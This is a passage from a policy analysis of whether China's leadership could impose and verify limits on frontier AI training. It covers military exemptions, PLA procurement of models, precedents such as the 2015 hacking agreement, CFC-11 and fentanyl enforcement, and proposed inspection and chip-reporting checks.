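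Civilian laws also leave the military to write its own rules. Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, leaves rules for military networks to the Central Military Commission. Article 54 of the Data Security Law does the same for military data. DigiChina's *Translation* says the commission writes the data rules separately from the law. The Chinese text adds that the rules should be based on the law, but it names no civilian agency to check that they are.

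| Civilian rule | Armed forces | State security and police |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 measures on generative AI | Outside the rules unless they offer a service to the public | The same |
| Cybersecurity Law | The commission regulates military networks separately | No general exemption, but a higher-level or other relevant agency corrects failures on government networks |
| Data Security Law | The commission writes the rules for military data | Both ministries help supervise other people's data and can demand it for investigations |

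These laws deal with hacking, leaks and public chatbots, so they don't settle whether a compute limit would apply to the PLA. A new rule on frontier models would probably leave military matters to the Central Military Commission as well, unless Xi insisted otherwise. Xi heads both the Party and the commission, and is the only person who could easily impose the same limit on companies, the military and the security services. The PLA's own inspectors would then have to enforce it within the military.

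### What soldiers, police and spies want from AI

Chinese doctrine describes "intelligentised" warfare as the third stage of military modernisation, after mechanisation and digital networking. The PLA wants AI to sort large amounts of data, speed up decisions and find weak points in an enemy's communications and sensors. It also hopes software can make up for officers whose judgement it doesn't trust.

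The best public evidence comes from notices in which military units invite companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Units wanted tools for finding ships and submarines, jamming satellites, making deepfakes and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons system.

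To see who won such work, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 award notices from the same two years and studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters of these organisations reported no state ownership. But the older defence industry still led, with state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties making up 11 of the 15 most frequent winners.

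DeepSeek quickly became popular with the PLA. Reuters found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, mostly from private suppliers. These documents are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. A January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited reports that military hospitals and mobilisation offices were already using DeepSeek.

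Some of the requests concern abilities that a safety tester would look for. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province that wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack". Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles.

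According to the Jamestown Foundation, some military researchers found that DeepSeek's V3 model could give unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The police have tried using DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video, but mostly use it to draft documents.

There is much less public evidence about the Ministry of State Security's own use of AI. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in September 2026 in a magazine run by the CAC. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen called AI the main arena of global technological competition, and described innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. He also called for a comprehensive system to be set up quickly to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

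Chen warned mainly about other people's AI. He wrote that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political and ideological security and expose weaknesses in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). InternetUA reported that he also feared countries with a lead in AI would cite national security to justify technology controls. His ministry could be a formidable enforcer against companies, but it is unlikely to volunteer for limits on itself because it is a spy agency that sees AI as a contest between great powers.

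The Ministry of State Security would also have a conflict of interest if it had to test models for hacking ability, because its specialists would learn which ones to use. It already appears to receive information useful for hacking. Since September 2021, companies have had to report newly discovered software flaws to MIIT within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that those reports reach the Ministry of State Security. American intelligence agencies would have the same conflict of interest if they tested models.

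### Whether the PLA could train a frontier model

As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories build all of China's most capable models. The armed forces mostly adapt models that others have built. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, judged it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry had built intelligence tools on models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and foreign companies. In one case, researchers at military institutes and two civilian universities adapted a small version of Meta's Llama to analyse public information.

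The PLA's known chip orders suit that kind of work. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen H100s to run research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. At the rate used earlier for these chips, sixteen of them would take about 500 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds

Other orders were larger or better hidden. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade, some of them shell firms. Suppliers often hid American chips inside servers described as Chinese. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and academies requested particular chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, nearly half the time Nvidia's A100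 or A800.

Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the documents show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Nvidia has an interest in playing the matter down, but the spending figures support its point. In the study by McFaul and colleagues, the 2,090 awards with published prices totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That total would pay for less than a quarter of the roughly $2.3 billion cluster needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

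This evidence has a serious gap, because public notices leave out classified purchases, and chip purchases for a secret training programme are very unlikely to appear in them. The PLA could certainly afford the cluster for such a programme, as it would cost around 1% of a year's military spending or less. The PLA also has experience with very large computers. Its National University of Defense Technology developed Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016.

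Skilled people and advanced chips would be harder to find. Most of the engineers who know how to train a frontier model work for about ten companies, which are short of chips themselves. An American official said DeepSeek had trained a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

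The PLA would therefore do better to use a civilian laboratory than to build its own. It could give a company a contract, declare the company's cluster a military site and let the same engineers keep working. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" already encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology. If an exemption covered any work done for the PLA, one contract could exempt a laboratory from a pause. A narrower exemption could let the PLA use and adapt finished models but not let anyone train a more capable one for it.

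If a limit did cover such contracts, its effect on the PLA would depend on the type of commitment. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would hardly affect the small adaptations in the public record. A pause would stop better models from arriving, but the PLA could keep using every open-weight model it had already downloaded. A testing duty would conflict most directly with military interests, because the unit in Anhui might want a model that failed for being too good at hacking. Officials could block that model's public release and still give it to the armed forces.

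The PLA might also be poor at testing models itself. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes Chinese experts' worries about the PLA's weak standards and evaluation practices and its ability to collect and manage data. Those worries date from 2024 or earlier, but if an exemption left testing to the PLA, it would depend on the skills these experts doubted.

### Giving up the army's businesses

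The PLA has obeyed at least one order that cost it a lot of money. In the 1980s Beijing encouraged military units to go into business to make up for small budgets. By the 1990s they ran thousands of companies, including hotels, nightclubs and factories, and some smuggled cars and oil. In July 1998 Jiang Zemin, who then led both the Party and the Central Military Commission, ordered the PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, to give up their businesses.

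By that December, according to official figures, the two forces had handed over 2,937 companies and closed another 3,928. Beijing partly compensated them with a larger military budget. Many senior officers also supported the order, because business was corrupting their units and distracting them from training.

The PLA gave up most of its large companies within five months, but its smaller businesses lasted for two decades. Units kept farms, rented out buildings and sold hospital care to civilians. In 2016 Xi gave them three years to stop such "paid services". China's 2019 defence white paper reported that the armed forces had ended more than 100,000 of these projects, 94% of the total.

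Limits on computing could follow the same pattern. Inspectors with the right to enter a base would find a large military cluster about as hard to overlook as a hotel chain. Officers could continue small experiments as easily as they could rent out a spare building. But the 1998 order let officers concentrate on fighting, while an AI limit would restrict something they now expect to need in a war. Extra money would do little to compensate them if they thought the American armed forces were still improving their models.

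### What the purges reveal

Xi can remove generals. In October 2022 the Party chose a new Central Military Commission made up of Xi and six officers. By the end of January 2026, the Party had expelled or begun investigating five of the six officers, including two vice-chairmen, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, and a former defence minister, Li Shangfu. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and another general of undermining the system that gives Xi, as the commission's chairman, the final say.

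Xi has removed the country's most senior soldier, and no known faction in the PLA has been able to stop the dismissals. He could presumably also close a military data centre. An officer who watched the dismissals would think carefully before defying an explicit order from him about AI.

The purges also suggest that Xi had been getting bad information from his commanders for years. Several cases involved equipment purchases, and the purges removed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that didn't open properly. Some missile specialists doubted the claim about water. Even if they are right, officers whom the Party later accused of serious corruption had risen to the PLA's highest posts.

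If commanders could deceive Xi about weapons he wanted, they could probably hide forbidden computing from him. A general might also deceive him out of professional duty, believing that China would lose a war without better AI. Fear of punishment deters officers most when they expect to be caught, and the purges have removed many of the senior people who would have to organise the search for violations.

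### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. It is a close precedent for an AI commitment because it required Xi to restrain secret work by military and intelligence units, and foreign companies could measure some of the result.

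The security company FireEye found that successful break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so Xi's promise can't explain all of it.

American pressure probably explains part of the earlier fall. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, and by August 2015 the US government was preparing sanctions. Changes inside China may also have contributed. Xi's anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for military hackers to sell stolen secrets privately, and a reorganisation at the end of 2015 brought many of the PLA's cyber units under one command. Hackers may also have become more selective and better at hiding, in which case FireEye's count overstated the decline.

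The hacking also did not stop completely. CrowdStrike, another security company, detected attempts against seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the earliest one day after it. Some operators may not have received new orders yet, or their superiors may have thought the targets were still allowed.

Commercial hacking later resumed, and the Ministry of State Security played a larger part in it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at America's National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with working with the ministry's Tianjin bureau to break into companies through the firms that managed those companies' computers. By then, relations between the two countries had badly deteriorated and a trade war was under way.

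Most plausibly, Xi could reduce this activity when he wanted to, but he didn't want to for long. The PLA's retreat also left room for another service to take over, so an AI commitment would have to name the Ministry of State Security and its contractors as well as the armed forces. It would also be harder to monitor than the 2015 agreement, for which companies could at least report break-ins.

### Human control of weapons

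The American and Chinese governments have found it easier to agree on how their armed forces should use AI than on what AI they may build. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by promising this. The promise didn't cover AI that warns of an attack or advises a leader how to respond. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader summit text from Seoul, which also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision.

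The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 goes beyond nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent telling CNBC that "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by super intelligence. He then gave a much narrower rule, that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out.

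Neither statement would slow the development of more capable models. A country could still train a model of any size, let it choose targets and have an officer approve each strike. An officer who approved hundreds of recommendations an hour would have little time to question them. Probasco and colleagues think binding agreements on military decision software are unlikely, but they favour continued talks that might lead to shared norms.

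### If both countries exempt their armed forces

The United States would very probably want a military exemption too. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. When Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk. At a summit on military AI in Spain that February, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, but China and the United States did not. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

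An agreement that exempted both sides' armed forces could still do some good at first, since private companies train the best models in both countries. It would also be far easier to negotiate, because neither side would have to discuss its secret programmes. But the exemption would become more valuable as the civilian limit began to work. If companies could use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, a military laboratory that used ten times as much could have the most capable model in the world, and few people outside the laboratory would know how it behaved.

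Each government would have to plan for that possibility, even if the other had no such laboratory. American officials would see every Chinese company with a PLA contract as a way around the limit, and Chinese officials would think the same about the Pentagon's suppliers. Either side might then start a secret programme in case the other had one, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

China and the United States could reduce the problem by exempting military use of AI while applying the same training limit to everyone. Both armed forces could still adapt existing models within a small compute allowance of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover almost all the work in the PLA's public tenders. Companies couldn't avoid the limit by signing a defence contract, because it would apply no matter who ordered the model. Xi has the authority to impose such a rule on the PLA but would have little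 reason to unless the American president also imposed it on the Pentagon.

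## How another country could tell whether China was complying

Other countries would struggle to tell whether China's government had been unable to prevent a breach or had chosen not to. If American officials found a forbidden training run in Guizhou, Beijing could reply that a local company had deceived it and that the run had now stopped. That could easily be true, since cities have often deceived Beijing about pollution and mining, but it could also be a lie. The excuse would be more believable the weaker Beijing's control over its provinces seemed.

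### A breach and the response to it

A simple example shows the problem. Suppose American officials think it equally likely that Beijing is sincere and that it means to cheat. They also think that a sincere Beijing with weak control would still suffer a visible breach in 40% of years, while a cheating one would show a breach in 80%. After a breach, they should update their odds like this:

new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance of a breach if sincere ÷ chance of a breach if cheating)

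Discovering a breach lowers the chance that Beijing is sincere from 50% to 33%. If control were so good that a sincere Beijing would suffer a breach in only 5% of years, the same discovery would lower the chance to about 6%. Weak control thus makes a breach weaker evidence of cheating. It also brings an honest government under suspicion eight times as often as strong control would.

Suppose the agreement also lets foreign inspectors into the site within days and gives Beijing a month to hand over the records and punish whoever was responsible. Assume that a sincere government would cooperate 90% of the time and a cheating one only 20%, because the records might implicate it. If Beijing cooperates, the chance that it is sincere rises from 33% to 69%. If it refuses, the chance drops to about 6%.

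These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why another country can learn more from Beijing's response to a breach than from the breach itself. Beijing decides whether inspectors get visas, even if it may not control every data centre in Guizhou. An agreement could therefore specify what Beijing must do after a local breach, and the other side could promise not to withdraw over a breach that Beijing reports and corrects. A cheating government might still sacrifice a small company to protect a large one, so inspectors would need contracts and payment records showing who ordered the run. The 2015 hacking agreement provided for talks and a hotline but no inspections, so outsiders could only guess why some break-in attempts continued.

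### The banned gas over eastern China

The closest precedent concerns CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once used as a refrigerant and to make insulating foam expand. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that China joined in 1991, developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018, American and European scientists reported in *Nature* that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and suspected new production in East Asia. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, traces what China did next, partly from notes taken at the treaty's meetings.

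The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its ingredients. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, Caixin reported. Factory staff said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. Staff at one plant in Hebei said they received tips about central government inspections, and that workers then piled up and hid the materials.

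Air monitoring gave stronger evidence. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan sample air that has passed over eastern China. Scientists can combine the readings with models of the wind to estimate how much of the gas each region emitted. In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published results from four such models. They estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This was 40% to 60% of the global increase. Most of eastern China's increase came from Shandong and Hebei, but the method couldn't locate the sources more precisely.

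At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation said EIA had made "baseless accusations". Of 19 companies that EIA had named, Chinese officials had found no evidence against nine, were waiting for test results on one, and were still investigating the others. By November, China had conceded that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak".

The environment ministry kept disputing the scale of the problem even after Rigby's study. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, told Caixin that 7,000 tonnes of emissions could mean tens of thousands of tonnes of illegal use, and asked who could be using so much. Caixin put the implied use at about 70,000 tonnes, more than the production quota for the main legal alternative. Hu's question was reasonable, but inspectors had already found that one company in Shandong made more than 1,000 tonnes in under a year.

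While the ministry disputed the science, it also searched for the gas. Between August and October 2018 it inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 at ten. China described its progress in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated. Officials fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan and destroyed three illegal plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning. In the summer of 2019, inspectors with portable detectors visited another 656 companies and sent samples from 37 of them to laboratories for retesting.

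The ministry also targeted the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which 16 Chinese plants generated as a by-product. From June 2019, it kept inspectors at all 16 every day, including holidays, and replaced each team after two weeks. It also told the plants to install continuous monitors. Ten chemical companies set up a hotline offering rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information on illegal production, sales or use.

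Measurements at the stations in South Korea and Japan then showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, roughly 10,000 less than in 2014–17. The enforcement drive probably caused only part of the fall. Emissions of two related gases fell one to two years earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017–18, partly before the drive began. Outsiders could confirm that emissions had fallen even though inspectors never found most of the producers. According to the trade website Cooling Post, EIA's Clare Perry said that the three plants could not account for the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year that the treaty's experts thought someone was making.

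Yang's account suggests that weak capacity was a bigger problem than bad faith. Regulators closely supervised about 50 chemical producers, but the foam industry consisted of many small companies, and nobody expected them to go back to using a banned gas. Inspectors had neither the equipment nor the procedures to detect it. An AI regulator who watched only the ten leading laboratories could similarly miss a smaller company that rented its chips.

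CFC-11 was also an easy case politically. The emissions were detected by foreign instruments that no Chinese official could tamper with. Foam makers had legal alternatives that cost only somewhat more, and no ministry or general needed the gas. Beijing had money and reputation at stake. China had received more than any other country from the fund that helps developing countries comply, and Japan warned that it might struggle to keep up its contributions if illegal production continued.

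HFC-23 shows that detection alone may achieve little. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and countries report how much they release. According to UNEP (2026), measurements at Gosan put eastern China's emissions in 2023 at about 5,600 tonnes, down from a peak of 8,000 tonnes in 2019 but still more than six times the 900 tonnes China reported for the whole country. In Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, an official named Seki said that the treaty's system took countries' reports of how much they had destroyed at face value. No non-compliance case was open at the time.

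Training a model leaves no airborne trace for other countries to detect. The nearest equivalent sign of a breach would be a new Chinese model that performed much better than its permitted computing power should allow. Foreign governments could test such a model, but they would learn of the breach only after its release. Beijing could also say that its engineers had found a more efficient method, and Chinese laboratories have found such methods before.

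### Fentanyl and the state of relations

The United States has asked China for years to stop exports of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and of the chemicals used to make it. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Chemists can evade a ban on particular versions of fentanyl by slightly altering the molecule. In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, Beijing placed the whole class of fentanyl-related substances under control. American authorities have since detected almost no fentanyl coming directly from China.

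The trade moved to Mexico, where criminal groups make the drug from precursor chemicals, mostly bought in China. Beijing finds the precursors harder to control because China's chemical industry is enormous, many of the chemicals have lawful uses, and traffickers can switch to ones that aren't on any list. In March 2025, the US State Department called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" and said China had often failed to act against companies selling unlisted precursors.

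Cooperation has also depended on matters unrelated to drugs. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore it, according to Radio Free Asia's *US officials headed to Beijing for fentanyl talks*. Brookings' *China's role in the fentanyl crisis* argues that Beijing treats help with law enforcement as a strategic tool, whereas Washington tries to keep drugs separate from the rest of the relationship.

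Washington has also mixed the two in practice. In February 2025, Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, and China's foreign minister complained that the United States had answered goodwill with tariffs. The US Supreme Court struck the tariff down a year later. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, China began requiring permits to export 13 precursors to North America. It added three in May 2026 and two in September, each time around another meeting between the two leaders, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026).

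Police cooperation has resumed too. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reported that Chinese police arrested 21 people in August 2026 over chemicals for making synthetic cannabinoids, in a case that involved the FBI. That month, a Chinese court convicted two other men of trafficking precursors, three years after American drug agents supplied the information.

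Even visible results are hard to attribute to China's actions. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,400 in 2025. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* uses government data and Reddit discussions to suggest that a major supply disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", caused much of the early decline. But the fall began in mid-2023, several months before Beijing agreed to resume cooperation, so the agreement can't have started it. Beijing may have acted earlier without announcing it, or something else may have caused the fall.

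The 2022 suspension was plainly a choice. The continuing trade in precursors probably reflects both limited capacity and limited interest, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributes. The same difficulty would arise under an AI agreement. A dispute over Taiwan could also end inspections abruptly. Negotiators could discourage either side from suspending inspections by agreeing that the other may resume training if it loses access for more than a few weeks.

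### Checks on an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed many ways to check an AI agreement, but most are untested. Singer called the science of verification "nascent" in the interview *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates how soon individual methods could be ready. The table uses that paper's estimate for interviews and whistleblowers, and the other entries are rough judgements.

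| Check | What it could catch in China | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | A large cluster missing from China's official list | Smuggled chips at small sites, and chips rented abroad | Needs no new technology |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, missing records or a run still under way | A run that ended before inspectors arrived, if staff erased the records | Possible once both sides agree on access |
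| Chip-based reporting | One model's training spread over several sites | Older chips without the feature, and chips that someone has altered | Probably years away on a large scale |
| Satellite and power data | An undeclared building that uses tens of megawatts | Whether a known data centre is training models or serving customers | Satellite pictures are available now, but power data need China's consent |
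| Interviews and whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment, false records and small experiments | Anything that staff are too frightened to reveal | Under a year |

A declaration is most useful when other governments can check it against other evidence. In the early 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that North Korea's declared plutonium didn't match their samples. The agency demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. Other governments could infer a good deal from the refusal, even without access. A declaration of China's computing power would at first be less reliable than a nuclear one, because Beijing itself has no agreed total. American officials would need to allow for honest mistakes, so a deliberate false figure could pass as one.

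China already accepts some foreign inspectors. The IAEA visits a few of its civilian nuclear sites, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit declared chemical plants. That convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection of any suspicious site, but no member has ever used the right. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a similar right for AI.

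Speed would matter more for AI than for chemicals. A developer can stop a training run in minutes, long before inspectors arrive, but can't quickly remove 29,000 chips from a building. Inspectors would therefore rely on counting chips and on records that the company couldn't delete. They would also be close to machines that held some of the company's most valuable secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists fear of Chinese espionage, general hostility and China's objections to American chip controls as obstacles to an international AI agency that includes China. An agency made up of American allies is more likely, according to the paper, but it would have no right to enter a data centre in Guizhou.

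Chip-based reporting could reduce the need for visits. In one design, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the whole run, and the inspectors repeat small parts of the training to check that the results match the fingerprints. This could let them confirm how much computation went into a model without watching the entire run.

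The main obstacle in China is distrust of whoever makes the chips. American officials would suspect Huawei of building in a way to cheat, and Chinese officials already suspect American chips. In July 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Both countries would have to help design the reporting system and be free to take sample chips apart. Even then, the system would cover only new chips, unless engineers could add it to the million or more already in China.

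An AI system could also examine a laboratory's confidential data and release only a verdict, such as whether a run stayed under the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that setting this up could take one to four years. Both governments would have to trust the AI system, which would be difficult when the agreement itself is about the dangers of AI.

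Satellites are better at finding buildings than at detecting training runs. A foreign government can't read Chinese electricity meters unless Beijing shares the data, and a busy commercial data centre would look much like one breaking the rules. A pause on all large training runs would be somewhat easier to check if companies agreed to switch off their dedicated training clusters, since a cold building is fairly good evidence that nothing is running in it.

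AI staff could reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes interviewing them in neutral places under guarantees of safety, offering whistleblowers asylum, and creating reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. Its estimate of less than a year seems right for setting up such a programme, but much too optimistic for getting Chinese engineers to use it. Leading engineers already need permission to travel, and the authorities could treat a report to foreigners as spying. Beijing is more willing to reward people who report to its own officials, as with the CFC-11 hotline. A joint office that passed each report to both governments at once might be a workable compromise, if Beijing promised not to prosecute anyone who used it.

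American testers could check whether a Chinese company had met a duty to test its model properly, which chip counts can't show, by repeating the tests. They can do this for many of the best Chinese models because laboratories publish the weights. If a model is far more dangerous than its Chinese results suggested, either the tests were poor or somebody concealed the results. This check wouldn't cover closed models or those used only internally. For those, outside evaluators would have to work inside the laboratory with access to its models and logs, as Amodei has proposed for American companies.

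### Binding limits, parallel efforts and distrust

Supporters of binding limits think voluntary restraint will fail because each side will assume the other is racing, so they want rules with inspections and penalties from the start. Under the draft treaty, an international technical body would monitor compliance, but the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort that builds on their own intelligence agencies. This makes sense because neither rival would accept an international body's word on a matter it considered vital. However, the treaty would work only if each government gave the other's intelligence agencies considerable help.

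Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because it believes its own security requires this, whatever the other does. The two governments would exchange warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities. He would accept a small risk of helping a rival, and would probably share, even with an adversary, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

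Under Sheehan's approach, American officials would use the talks to judge whether their Chinese counterparts understood a risk and had put serious work into testing for it, so they wouldn't have to believe Chinese promises. He also rejects any deal in which China offers more safety in return for looser chip controls, because he thinks half-hearted safety work done as a concession won't succeed. If such a deal is all Chinese officials want, he says, the United States should walk away.

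Parallel efforts would suit a testing duty well, since a country gains from knowing whether its own models are dangerous even if its rival doesn't test. They offer much less support for a pause, because few governments would stop their leading companies for a year without some assurance that a rival had stopped too. Sheehan accepts that parallel efforts might not be enough and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

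A harsher American view is that no Chinese promise can be relied on. One example in its favour is that Xi, standing beside Barack Obama in September 2015, said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and China later put missiles on its bases there. Weak capacity can't excuse this, because the armed forces did the work openly. The later return of commercial hacking also supports this view. But Beijing greatly reduced direct fentanyl shipments and CFC-11 emissions, both of which foreigners could measure. The record gives good reason to refuse an AI agreement without checks, but less reason to refuse one that would reveal a breach soon enough for the other side to respond before it lost much.

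Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust the United States. It left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. American spies also worked among the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, so Beijing has grounds to fear that AI inspectors would spy too. And an American president may be unable to keep his promises, because Congress can refuse to pass the necessary law, courts can block an order, and the next president can reverse it.

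The American government hasn't shown that it wants such a commitment either. In September 2026, Leicht said that Trump had indicated no interest in the slowdown that several AI companies were asking for, and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Singer expected China's own opposition to soften if its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their models. If both governments changed their minds, China would surely demand the same access it gave. American companies would then have to let Chinese inspectors count their chips, read their training records and interview their engineers.
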